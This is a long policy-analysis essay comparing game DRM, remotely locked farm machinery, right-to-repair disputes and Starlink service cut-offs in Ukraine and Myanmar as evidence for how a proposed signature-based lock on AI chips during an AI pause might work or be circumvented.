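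It is unclear whether anyone has beaten the 14-day check. PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO выпустили обновления гипервизор-взломов для Monster Hunter Stories 3 и NBA 2K26* reports that DenuvOwO had released an updated bypass for *NBA 2K26* by early July 2026. The game had received the check more than two months earlier, so the bypass may defeat the check. But the announcement did not mention the check, and pirates could have started from a copy that predated it. A full crack also exists for another 2K game, *Mafia: The Old Country*, but the reports of the 14-day check do not list that game.

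2K's later decisions do not suggest that the check solved its problem. PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto теряет клиентов* reported that *NBA 2K27* was the first game in the series for several years to come out without Denuvo. 2K's parent company, Take-Two, also removed Denuvo from *PGA Tour 2K25*, according to PlayGround.ru. The companies could equally have dropped Denuvo because of its price or complaints from customers.

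The check makes paying players more dependent on Denuvo's server. With a one-time token, an outage stops only those who are installing a game or have changed their PC. With a 14-day token that the game renews only after it expires, a one-day outage would stop about one regular player in fourteen, because that many need a new token on any given day. Renewing tokens a few days early would prevent nearly all of these interruptions, and Windows gets through long server failures this way.

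Early renewal matters even more for Buterin's chips, because their permissions would all expire at once. The three bodies could, for example, publish each signature several days before the previous one expires. This would delay a pause no more than a short grace period would.

In the same week in April, players reported that Sony had added 30-day timers to newly bought digital games for its PlayStation 4 and 5 consoles. They believed a game would become unplayable if the console did not go online within that time. Sony had not confirmed this when VGC wrote about it, so the evidence for the check comes from players' observations. The timers alone do not show what happens when they reach zero, or whether they restart after a successful check. If a timer runs only once, Sony's check is a one-time check with a deadline, but if it restarts after every check, it is a renewable permission about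 four times as long as Buterin's.

### Denuvo's search for voices38

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games, from *FIFA 20* to *Resident Evil Requiem*. Denuvo does not own the copyright in any of them, but it sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a digital lock on a copyrighted work and lets anyone harmed by the bypass sue. Van der Sar wrote in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that he believed this was the first time Denuvo had sued a cracker in the United States. The lawsuit did not list other games that voices38 had cracked in the preceding weeks.

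The cracker replied on Reddit, "Everything will continue as normal," according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026).

The suit had more effect on people it did not name. Within two weeks, DenuvOwO, a group that had bypassed Denuvo in more than 60 games, disbanded. Sobiraj (2026) reports in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* that a member confirmed the breakup and that the CrackWatch account on X attributed it to the lawsuit. One forum user suspected that every release contained the source code of the bypass, in which case others could easily continue the work. Sobiraj also noted that another group, RUNE, had learned to defeat Denuvo, even when it was combined with a second protection program.

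Denuvo still had to find out whom it was suing. In October the court allowed it to demand records from Reddit, the chat service Discord and Valve, the company behind Steam. Discord had only a deleted account with no email address, phone number or IP address. Reddit objected and handed over nothing. Valve produced records for seven accounts, with seven email addresses, differing billing names and links to countries including Germany, Brazil, India and Kazakhstan. Someone had deleted one of these accounts on the day the court approved the demands.

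Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that by late November Denuvo had not identified voices38 and was asking for 90 more days. It planned to pursue email and internet providers, a private file-sharing site and cryptocurrency payments. The cracker kept releasing cracks, including one for *Phantom Blade Zero* a few days before the report.

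Large data centres can't operate anonymously, but whoever finds a way round a chip's lock could stay anonymous, as the game cracker voices38 has, and leave the data centres' owners to decide whether to use the method.

### Outages, a lapsed domain and a closed game

Crackers have bypassed online checks, but some of the best-known failures of online games stopped paying customers from playing. In most of these cases, nobody published how many were affected.

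| Case | Cause | Duration | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubisoft games, March 2010 | An attack on the servers | About 6½ hours | About 5% of players, by Ubisoft's account |
| *Diablo III*, May 2012 | Too many players at launch | Hours on the first day, with further trouble afterwards | No count; about 4.7 million people had the game |
| *SimCity*, March 2013 | Too many players at launch | Most of a week | No count; 1.1 million copies sold in two weeks |
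| Denuvo, November 2021 | Apparently a lapsed domain name | Several hours | No count |
| *The Crew*, March 2024 | The publisher closed the servers | Permanent | Every remaining player; about 12 million people had played it over the years |

Ubisoft had just introduced a lock that required a constant internet connection, even for someone playing *Assassin's Creed II* alone. On Sunday 7 March 2010, attackers sent so much traffic that the servers could not reply, and some owners of that game and *Silent Hunter 5* could not start their games. Outsiders had abused the lock to shut out paying customers without breaking into anything or stealing a key. Ubisoft later relaxed the rule in some of its games to require a connection only at startup.

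Ordinary customers, rather than attackers, overloaded the servers for *Diablo III* and *SimCity*. So many people tried to log in to *Diablo III* on 15 May 2012 that "Error 37", the message that the servers were busy, became a joke among players. *SimCity* had a worse launch, and EA responded by adding servers, switching off some features to reduce the load and offering buyers another game for free. A year after the launch, EA released an update that let people play alone offline.

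Overload of this kind would be a much smaller risk for Buterin's scheme. A game server has to handle each player separately, and a Denuvo token works on only one PC, so the load grows with the number of players. Buterin's three bodies would produce a single set of signatures each week that worked for every chip in the world, and anyone could share copies. Flooding one website would achieve little if many other sites had the same signatures.

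That would also help with the kind of fault that struck Denuvo in 2021. On 7 November many people could not start games they had bought, apparently because the registration of an internet domain used by Denuvo's checks had expired. The servers may have been working, but the games could no longer find them. An expired certificate can disable hardware in much the same way. A data centre could receive copies of a chip's signatures by another route if it had set one up beforehand.

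Ubisoft stopped selling the racing game *The Crew* in December 2023 and shut down its servers on 31 March 2024, citing server infrastructure costs and expiring licences. The game needed the servers even for solo races, so it stopped working for everyone, including people who had bought it on disc. Ubisoft offered refunds only to recent buyers. The closure set off a campaign called Stop Killing Games, and more than a million Europeans signed a petition asking the European Union to make publishers leave their games playable.

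Fans released a working substitute for the servers in September 2025, almost a year and a half after the closure. The owner of a chip with Buterin's lock would be worse off than those players, because no amount of work can produce a missing signature. If one of the three bodies lost its funding or broke up over a political dispute, every chip would stop within a week and stay off, unless the designers had built in a way to accept a successor's key from the start. Whoever could appoint that successor would hold much of the power that Buterin wanted to divide among three bodies.

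## The tractors taken from Melitopol

Few people can afford to ruin combine harvesters while looking for a way around their locks, as game crackers can with copies of a game, and the harvesters' locks involve hardware as well as software. In the best-known case of farm machines being locked remotely, Russian soldiers emptied a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, Ukraine, in the spring of 2022, having occupied the city since early March. The harvesters they took to Chechnya, in southern Russia, reportedly would not start.

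### What CNN reported

The story comes from a CNN report of 1 May 2022 by Fylyppov and Lister, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Russian soldiers first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder from the dealership. Over the next few weeks they took everything else, 27 machines in all, worth nearly $5 million. The combines cost $300,000 each. Rival groups of soldiers came, some in the morning and some in the evening, and at least one of their trucks appeared to be military.

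Some of the machines went only to a nearby village, but others travelled more than 700 miles overland to Chechnya. Their GPS equipment showed the route and last placed them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. CNN's source said that when the soldiers got there, they "could not even turn them on, because the harvesters were locked remotely." At the time of CNN's report, the machines seemed to be standing idle on a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital.

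Nearly all of this account comes from one businessman in the Melitopol area, whose name CNN withheld for his safety. He was hundreds of miles from the harvesters when they failed to start, so he presumably heard about it from someone else or inferred it from data the machines sent back.

Some separate support comes from Facebook, where the dealership's owner, Agrotek, had posted about the thefts several times in the preceding two months, according to DW. Väderstad, a Swedish company that had made some of the stolen machinery, commented on the posts that someone had locked the machines remotely. Agrotek was in a good position to know what it had lost. Väderstad could speak for its own products but may only have been repeating what it had heard about Deere's harvesters.

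A video that circulated with the story adds no evidence about the Melitopol theft. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* included the footage, which shows tractors and combines on trucks with a police escort. According to its Ukrainian caption, the machines came from the Donetsk region, whereas Melitopol is in the Zaporizhzhia region.

It is also unclear how many machines the lock stopped. CNN's opening lines say that the thieves could not use any of the equipment, but its source spoke only of the harvesters. A photo caption in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) says that "some" of the equipment was disabled. The number could be anything from a few harvesters to all 27 machines.

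### Who locked them

CNN reported that the machines had been locked but didn't say who had done it, and other outlets named different parties. Farm Equipment and The Washington Times (2022) credited the dealership. Telishevska, in *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya*, credited the owners. Pig Business credited John Deere in its headline, *John Deere vergrendelt door Russen gestolen landbouwmachines*. The Drive noted that none of the reports it had seen named anyone. It asked Deere but had received no answer when it published. Reichenberger also asked the major manufacturers, without success.

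If we knew whether the dealership or Deere sent the order, we would know more about who can stop a tractor remotely. If the dealership sent it, other dealerships can probably do the same, so many people could misuse the lock or give away a password. If Deere sent it, an American company intervened in a war by disabling equipment on Russian territory, and it could presumably do the same anywhere its machines are connected.

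The location of the people who control the lock matters too. If they had all worked at the dealership the soldiers held, the soldiers could have forced them to open the lock. Farm Equipment describes Agrotek as a chain of eight stores, so staff in another city may have been able to act out of the soldiers' reach. Buterin's scheme would protect better against this kind of coercion, because an army that seized a data centre during a pause would need signatures from three organisations to run the chips, and those organisations could be on three continents.

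### From a server to an engine

None of these reports explains how the lock at Melitopol worked, but locks on farm and construction machines generally work the same way. Someone at the manufacturer or dealer selects a machine by its serial number and orders the lock. A server sends the order over the mobile phone network, or by satellite, to a modem on the machine. The modem passes it to the control units, small computers that run the engine, the hydraulics and other parts. One of these units stores the order in memory and then either prevents the engine from starting or lets it start but disables the parts that do the work. A careful designer makes the lock wait until the machine is standing still, because a harvester that stops suddenly on a public road could kill someone.

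Deere's machines have for years had the data link that remote disabling requires. A contract that John Deere (2018) published in Ukrainian covers its JDLink service in Ukraine, Russia and many other countries, and describes a system of hardware, software and services that customers buy through dealers. The link alone does not prove that anyone can stop a machine through it.

Once a machine has stored the order to stop, cutting the connection no longer helps the thief. If the connection is lost before the order arrives, the machine keeps running, because it stops only when it receives the order. The server can hold the order until the machine reconnects, but a thief who understands the system will try to keep the machine offline.

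The thieves at Melitopol evidently did not disable the connection, at least on the machines that reported their positions as far as Chechnya. Whoever was entitled to lock those machines probably had days or even weeks to do it. The case therefore shows that a stop command can work against thieves who don't expect one. Professional tractor thieves, or a government that has read about Melitopol, would be a harder test.

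A manufacturer could deal with cut connections by giving each machine a renewable permission to run, so that it locks itself after, say, 30 days without contact. But a combine spends most of the year in a shed, often with poor reception, and might then fail to start when the harvest begins. A thief who cut the connection would still have 30 days of use, which is enough to bring in a harvest.

This trade-off is much more favourable for AI chips, which run all year round in buildings with excellent connections. Buterin's lock would suit a data centre better than a farm, and many of the objections to renewable permissions come from farming.

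### Consultants, modified firmware and concrete pumps

CNN's source said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. He added that the thieves could still make some money by selling the harvesters for parts. It is unknown what happened to the machines after that. The consultants may have bypassed the lock within a month, or the harvesters may have ended up as spare parts.

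The soldiers took the first machines in March at the earliest, and CNN published its report on 1 May, so it covers at most two months of the lock's use. A pause on AI would have to hold for one or two years, and the owners of the chips would have far more money to spend on consultants than people with a few stolen harvesters.

The consultants had some reason for optimism, because a trade in modified firmware for farm machines already existed. Press reports described it in 2017, and DW mentions that some American farmers have used pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to get round restrictions on repairs. In 2022 a security researcher demonstrated full access to a Deere display, the touchscreen computer in the cab. These cases show that people outside the company had learned to read and change its software, and that farmers with no interest in hacking were willing to use the results.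 They don't show that anyone could have unlocked the Melitopol harvesters, because software that diagnoses faults may not be able to cancel an anti-theft lock, and someone with full control of the display may not be able to control the unit that starts the engine.

Construction machinery is a clearer case of circumvention. Chinese manufacturers sell concrete pumps on credit and fit them with satellite-linked locks so they can stop a pump if the buyer falls behind on payments. Xu Qiang removed these locks for buyers, and China's Supreme People's Court made his prosecution Guiding Case No. 103, which other courts are expected to follow in similar cases. According to China Daily's *SPC releases guiding cases on cyber crimes* (2018), the case establishes that a smart remote monitoring system counts as a computer information system, so anyone who damages one so that it no longer works properly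 commits the crime of destroying such a system. China Daily does not report how many pumps Xu unlocked, what he charged or what sentence he received.

The owner of an AI chip during a pause would be in much the same position as Xu's customers. They had not stolen their machines, which they kept in their own yards and earned money with, and they had a strong reason to get them working again. They needed no technical skill because they could hire someone who had it. The court chose the case as a guide for others, which suggests that it expected more like it, but we can't tell from a single prosecution how common the practice was.

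There are no good totals for farm machines either. Ukraine had about 130,000 tractors and 28,000 combines before the war, according to figures Reichenberger cites, so the 27 machines from Melitopol were about one in 5,900. Russian forces also stole farm equipment elsewhere in the country, but stolen tractors that start normally do not make the international news. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the stolen machines had a lock, how many were actually locked, or how many are working in Russian fields today.

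### The dispute over repairs

Farmers in the United States accuse Deere of using software against its customers. Farmers filed lawsuits in 2022, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued together with several states in January 2025. Ferguson (2026), *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarises the FTC's allegation that Deere gave the fully working version of its repair software only to authorised dealers, so farmers had to pay more and wait longer for repairs.

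When a sensor in a tractor's exhaust system fails, the engine's software can reduce its power to limit pollution. The farmer can buy and fit a new sensor, but the tractor may not return to full power until someone resets the engine with the right software. If only dealers have that software, the farmer has to wait for a dealer, perhaps with rain coming and wheat still to harvest.

This is a repair restriction, not a remote lock. A fault stops or slows the tractor, and the dealer controls how soon it works again. The two may feel much the same to the farmer, but the lawsuits are not evidence that Deere has ever remotely stopped a working tractor to punish a customer. The accusations over hidden repair locks on Polish trains go further. DW reports a worry that manufacturers could disable vehicles for any reason. The Melitopol case makes that worry reasonable, because a command that stops a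 stolen harvester would also stop a farmer's own.

Deere denies wrongdoing. When it announced its settlement with the farmers, it stressed that there had been "no finding of wrongdoing" and said it was committed to giving customers and other repairers access to repair resources (John Deere, 2026). Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026) explains that manufacturers in general defend the restrictions as protecting their intellectual property and keeping products safe. It adds that in a 2021 report to Congress, the FTC accepted that intellectual property mattered but found many of the other justifications less persuasive.

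The main terms of the two settlements are in Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval*, a News From The States article, and the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which the FTC and Deere submitted to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois.

| | Settlement with farmers | Settlement with the FTC and five states |
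|---|---|---|
| Money | $99 million for owners who paid dealers for certain repairs between January 2018 and May 2026 | $1 million towards the states' costs |
| Repair tools | The digital tools that maintenance, diagnosis and repair require, on fair and reasonable terms | Tools equivalent to those that dealers get, on fair and reasonable terms |
| Duration of the duty to supply tools | 10 years | 10 years |
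| Admission by Deere | None | None |
| Court approval | Preliminary; final hearing on 19 January 2027 | Submitted on 8 July 2026; Deere agreed to comply while waiting |

Farmers may receive less than half of the $99 million. Lawyers may take up to $45 million in fees and $6 million in expenses, according to *John Deere Settlement* (2026) by Farm Action, a group that thinks the deal falls far short. If they take the full amounts, no more than $48 million will be left for over 200,000 class members, or less than $240 each on average, although only those who file a claim will get anything. Still, the fund covers 26% to 53% of the estimated overcharges, well above the typical 5% to 15%, according to an article in The Drive quoted in Tsai's *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026). Those percentages imply that dealers overcharged farmers by roughly $190 million to $380 million in total.

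The FTC's order includes terms meant to keep Deere from restricting repairs again. Once more than half of Deere's American dealer locations have a new repair tool, Deere must also make it available to farmers and independent repairers if it does the same job as an existing tool or they need it for repairs. Deere must tell its dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs. It must also report to the FTC every 60 days until it has released all the tools, and then once a year.

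Deere's repair service for owners had only about a thousand daily users a year after launch, according to a WIRED article that Tsai quotes. WIRED thought many customers did not know about the service.

### Repair tools that open locks

The repair dispute is relevant to Melitopol because an appendix to the FTC's order covers electronic locks. The functions that Deere must offer owners and independent repairers include "disabling and resetting any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" so that they can diagnose, maintain or repair a machine. An immobiliser keeps the engine from starting without authorisation.

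The request makes sense for repairs, because a machine may treat a replacement control unit as a sign of theft. But it also means many more people will have tools that can open locks. The order allows some safeguards. The software has to check who the user is and whether that person may see the details of that particular machine, and Deere can require an independent repairer to have the owner's consent.

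These checks are easiest to enforce when the tool is online. But by 31 December 2026, Deere must also let people diagnose and reprogram machines offline, which farmers need in places without reception. The order does not specify whether the offline mode must be able to reset locks. If someone can reset a lock offline, Deere's server will not be able to check at that moment whether the machine has been reported stolen.

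Lawmakers have not settled on one way to resolve this conflict. Maine's repair law for cars exempts immobilisers and other electronic security features, as Faegre Drinker notes, while the order for Deere's tractors expressly includes them. Thirteen states now have some kind of repair law, and several of these laws cover a broad range of equipment. If a similar law applied to AI chips, it would probably need an explicit exception for the lock. Otherwise a data centre would have a legal right to the tool that resets it.

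The safest design for an AI chip would have no repair function for the lock. If the part that checks the signatures broke, the owner would have to replace the chip. Replacing a $300,000 combine because its lock broke would be absurd, but a data centre could absorb the cost of replacing chips. If the checking part failed in one chip out of a thousand each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them a year. At $30,000 per chip, that comes to $3 million a year, or 0.1% of what all the chips cost.

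## Starlink terminals in war zones and scam compounds

The harvesters that Russian soldiers took from Melitopol contained everything they needed to bring in a crop, so a good mechanic with enough time might have got them running again. A Starlink terminal, however, is a dish that connects its owner to the internet through thousands of SpaceX satellites and is useless without them. SpaceX can therefore disable a terminal by refusing to serve it, without needing a lock inside.

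Both armies in Ukraine came to depend on Starlink. Since 2022 SpaceX has limited its use there, first by restricting the areas where terminals work, then by cutting off terminals that move too fast, and finally by allowing only terminals on an approved list to connect.

### How the network refuses a terminal

Every terminal has an identification number and a secret key, which it uses to prove its identity to the network. SpaceX's records link that identity to a customer's account. The network also needs the terminal's location. The satellites serve the ground in hexagonal cells roughly 20 kilometres across, and the network uses the location to aim a beam at the right cell. A terminal that reported a false position hundreds of kilometres away would get no signal. Two positions a few seconds apart also give the terminal's speed.

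SpaceX can therefore refuse service to a single terminal, or to every terminal on an account, in a cell, moving above a certain speed, or missing from a list. It can also combine these rules, for example by exempting some accounts from a speed limit.

A user who has been refused service can't restore it by altering the terminal. In August 2022 Lennert Wouters, a security researcher at the Belgian university KU Leuven, showed that he could take over a terminal's software with a home-made circuit board that cost about $25. That much control over a PC would be enough to bypass Windows activation, but it didn't bypass Starlink's lock. SpaceX uses its own equipment, which the terminal's owner can't reach, to control who gets service.

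The remaining workaround is to pass for an accepted customer. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) reports that Ruslan Leviev, founder of the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, thought Russian soldiers might be able to change their terminals' serial numbers. That would work only if the network checked nothing but the serial number, a weakness it would share with many blocklists of stolen phones. If the network also checks the secret key, finding a real person to register a real terminal is much easier than impersonating another terminal.

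### Limits by area, 2022 to 2025

SpaceX first controlled the use of Starlink in the war by geofencing, which limits service by location. It did not offer service in Russia or in Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, but the drones lost their Starlink connection near the Crimean coast. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off the coverage. Isaacson later corrected this. There had been no coverage near Crimea, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to switch it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". The first version still circulates, for example in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown* (2026), which states that Musk cut off access and sabotaged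 the attack.

In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had told a senior engineer in late September 2022 to switch off Starlink coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order. At least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that troops trying to surround the town of Beryslav lost contact and failed to complete the encirclement. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report "inaccurate" without saying which parts were wrong, and pointed to an earlier statement that the company was fully committed to serving Ukraine.

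Even without such an order, it is hard to keep coverage boundaries current as a front line moves. In October 2022 the Financial Times reported that Ukrainian troops were losing their connections as they advanced into newly liberated territory. If SpaceX had drawn the boundary to keep Russians from using the service, the Ukrainians had crossed it before SpaceX moved it.

The map did even less to keep Russians off Starlink in occupied Ukraine. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that Russian units had been using Starlink for stationary communications since at least the end of 2023. Euromaidan Press reports that they bought terminals through shell companies in countries including the United Arab Emirates and used accounts registered outside Russia. In February 2024 Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said the Russians had thousands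 of terminals. SpaceX said that it did no business with the Russian government or military and that it deactivated terminals when it found a sanctioned party using them.

Geofencing was difficult on the front line because a cell 20 kilometres across contains soldiers from both sides, so a rule based on area either connects both armies or cuts off both. It works well over Russia, where SpaceX has no customers to protect. Ukraine has had to ask for an exception to use Starlink there, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said his Defence Ministry had sought American approval, and more than $1 billion, to do so, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

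### A speed limit and then a list

Russia's use of Starlink became much more dangerous to Ukraine when Russian units began putting terminals on drones in late 2025. The satellite link resists jamming and lets a pilot steer by live video from far away. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that with Starlink, cheap plywood-and-foam drones with an average range of 30 kilometres could hit vehicles on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front. Khimich writes that on 26 January 2026 a Starlink-controlled drone circled over Kyiv for several hours and nobody stopped it.

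SpaceX first responded in the last days of January with a speed limit. Terminals lost their connection above roughly 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, a threshold just below the cruising speed of Russia's fixed-wing drones, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*. A speed limit can be applied without knowing who owns a terminal, but it doesn't affect a stationary dish in a trench, and it can also disconnect a friendly drone or an ambulance on a fast road. Ukraine's drones could keep flying because they used military accounts that were exempt.

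The allowlist followed within days. Since 2 February, a terminal anywhere in Ukraine has worked only if its identifiers are on it. Ukraine decides which terminals to list, and SpaceX blocks the rest. Civilians register at post offices and public service centres. Soldiers register through DELTA, a military communications system, and don't have to tell their units about privately owned terminals, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*.

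| Rule | What SpaceX refuses | Which Russian use it misses | Whom it can hit by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Every terminal in certain cells | Terminals in cells where Ukrainians also need service | Ukrainians advancing into a cell that is switched off |
| Speed | Terminals moving faster than a threshold | Terminals in trenches, command posts and slow vehicles | Fast vehicles and drones without an exempt account |
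| Allowlist | Every terminal in Ukraine that is not registered | Terminals that someone has registered under a false pretext | Ukrainians who have not registered yet |

With the allowlist, SpaceX refused any terminal that no one had vouched for, so it no longer had to work out which ones were Russian. Until then, unknown terminals had worked by default.

### What Russian units lost

On the evening of 4 February, Russian terminals stopped working along most of the front. A pro-war Russian Telegram channel, Belorussian Silovik, wrote that almost 90% of units had no satellite internet, according to Charter 97's *Starlink Terminals Were Massively Disconnected From Russian Military In Ukraine* (2026), which took the story from The Moscow Times. The figure is one blogger's estimate from the first night, with no explanation of how he arrived at it. Russian bloggers had no obvious reason to exaggerate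 a Ukrainian success, but many were angry with their high command and wanted to show how badly it had prepared.

Ukrainian officials made the largest claims about the fighting. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said only that attacks had decreased in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Neither gave a count of assaults before and after the terminals were blocked.

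Soldiers at the front were even more cautious. An officer in the Azov Corps told Euromaidan Press that most Russian terminals in his area had become "bricks", but the Russians were still flying drones. A soldier from another brigade had noticed some loss of coordination but "nothing substantial as of now". Rob Lee, a researcher who often visits the front, agreed that the cut-off had disrupted Russian units but expected them to adapt.

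By late February, independent analysts had come to expect the block to hamper Russian forces but not stop them. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged that it was already weakening Russian strikes far behind the front but would probably not end the campaign against Ukrainian supply lines. Kolomychenko, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expected inconvenience and inefficiency but not a collapse of command, because the Russians still had radios and buried fibre-optic cables. The block had clearly cut off most of the users it targeted, but it hurt them less than the first reports suggested because they had other ways to communicate.

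If 90% of units lost service, then c, the share that escaped the lock, was about 10% on the first night, twice the 5% at which a pause on AI would start to miss its target. But the 90% figure counts units rather than terminals, and it is too weak to support much of an argument. The episode does show that a network's operator can cut off most of a large army within hours, without anybody going near the equipment.

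Some Ukrainians lost service too. A Ukrainian soldier told Politico that unregistered Ukrainian terminals had stopped working in some places, and Beskrestnov said this happened only where units had not registered in time. TWZ reported that the list was updated only once a day, so a soldier who had registered might still have to wait for service. Nobody has published a count of the Ukrainian terminals affected. Kolomychenko says Ukraine's forces have acquired hundreds of thousands of terminals. If the total was 200,000 and 1% missed the deadline, 2,000 terminals would have stopped working.

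### Terminals registered by Ukrainians

The Russians soon looked for Ukrainians who would register terminals for them. In July 2026 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, detained a man in Dnipro who it said had activated more than 1,000 terminals for Russian forces (РБК-Україна, *Активував росіянам понад 1000 Starlink. СБУ затримала агента РФ у Дніпрі*, 2026). *СБУ викрила масштабну схему активації Starlink для росіян* (Алєксєєв, 2026) reports that Russian intelligence had found him through Telegram channels for people looking for easy money, and that after his arrest the SBU blocked every terminal he had registered.

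Other known cases are smaller. A Russian agent registered 27 terminals in Izium, and one later turned up with Russian troops in the occupied part of the Zaporizhzhia region, according to Ракурс's *Российский агент зарегистрировал для оккупантов 27 «Старлинков»*. In October the SBU detained an 18-year-old who had tried to activate 148 terminals and faces life in prison for treason (24 Канал's *Намеревался активировать 148 терминалов* (2026)).

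These numbers come from the agency that made the arrests and cover only the people it caught. Still, 1,000 terminals is a lot for one man to restore. It would be a fifth of the Russians' terminals if they had 5,000 before February, or a twentieth if they had 20,000. The terminals could have worked for up to 25 weeks, from the start of the list until his arrest.

The weak point was registration, so nobody had to break any cryptography or open a terminal. Ukraine had made registration free and quick, with little paperwork, to keep its own people from losing service. Stricter checks would have blocked more Russian agents, but also more Ukrainian farmers and medics.

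Buterin's scheme has no list, so false registrations would not help anyone during a pause. But it exempts consumer hardware, and Khimich's main point about Starlink applies to that exemption. He argues that the owner of a platform anyone can buy cannot reliably keep out people who want it for war, and so has to restrict civilian sales or accept some abuse. Someone who wanted to train AI during a pause could try using large numbers of chips that the rules treat as consumer products.

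The Russians also began to replace Starlink. At first they used Wi-Fi bridges, mobile networks and more fibre-optic cable, which are slower to set up and easier to destroy. By October they were building their own satellite network, Rassvet, and Ukraine had named 49 Russian and Belarusian companies involved (Katola, 2026, *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off*). A satellite network takes years to build, as does an AI chip industry. But a government that expects someone to lock its chips has the same reason to start making unlocked ones, and every unlocked chip lowers s, the share of the world's compute that has the lock.

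### Scam compounds in Myanmar

Along Myanmar's border with Thailand, criminal gangs run large compounds where workers, many of them trafficked and held by force, cheat people around the world out of their savings. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity and internet to several of these border areas. The gangs turned to generators and Starlink, which had no licence to operate in Myanmar. Photographs showed rows of dishes on the compounds' roofs.

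On 20 October 2025 Myanmar's military announced that it had raided KK Park, one of the best-known scam compounds, and seized 30 Starlink terminals. Two days later Lauren Dreyer, a SpaceX vice president, said the company had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected scam centres in the country. SpaceX had remotely disabled more than eighty times as many terminals as the soldiers had seized.

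More than 1,500 people fled from KK Park to Thailand in the following days. Soldiers had just raided the compound, so it is hard to know how much Starlink contributed to the exodus. Some gangs moved to other compounds and carried on. In November American prosecutors obtained warrants to seize Starlink terminals and accounts linked to scam centres, which suggests that the October action had not ended the centres' use of Starlink.

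SpaceX gave only the number of kits it disabled, which doesn't show what share of the scam centres' kits it missed or how many of the 2,500 belonged to innocent customers. Aid workers, clinics and opponents of the military also use Starlink in Myanmar because the government often shuts down ordinary internet connections, and some of their kits may have been "in the vicinity" of a scam centre.

The more serious criticism is that SpaceX acted late. Activists and politicians had been warning about Starlink in the compounds since 2024. The company knew where every terminal was, and the locations of compounds such as KK Park were publicly known. Remote disabling helps only if whoever controls it decides to use it, and in peacetime SpaceX had little commercial reason to look for customers to cut off.

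### Worldwide outages

On 24 July 2025 Starlink went down around the world for about two and a half hours. It had more than six million customers in about 140 countries at the time. Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink engineering, attributed the outage to a failure of internal software that runs the core of the network. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, said Starlink was down along the entire front and that some units had flown missions without a video feed.

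A soldier whose terminal stopped working that night could not have known whether the software had failed or Musk had decided to cut off service. Reuters published its report on the 2022 cut-off the next day.

A two-and-a-half-hour outage would hardly affect Buterin's chips because, unlike Starlink, they don't have to be connected at every moment. Each chip needs only one small message a week.

Starlink's outage of several hours in April 2023 is a better warning. Musk said the cause was an expired certificate at a ground station. A certificate is a digital document, signed with a secret key, that lets one machine trust another, and its expiry date is set when it is issued. SpaceX's engineers can land rockets on ships, but they missed a renewal date they could have known in advance. For AI chips that need signatures to run, three international bodies would have to meet such a deadline every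 week for decades.

### Ukraine's drones at 160 kilometres an hour

In February 2026 an American engineer serving with Azov told Euromaidan Press that Musk "could just as easily switch off Ukraine's command and control", and eight months later someone partly switched it off.

Ukraine's military had been using Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments. On the night of 14 October, its terminals began losing their connections on fast-moving drones, at speeds ranging from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). By 15 October they worked again at up to 160. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) instead puts the lowest limit on the second day. Beskrestnov said the military had received no warning and several missions had failed, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used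 by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

The mechanism was probably the speed limit that SpaceX had set in February to stop Russian drones. Ukraine had welcomed the limit, and SpaceX had exempted Ukraine's military accounts from it. When the exemption disappeared, Ukrainian drones lost their connection at about the speed meant to cut off Russian ones.

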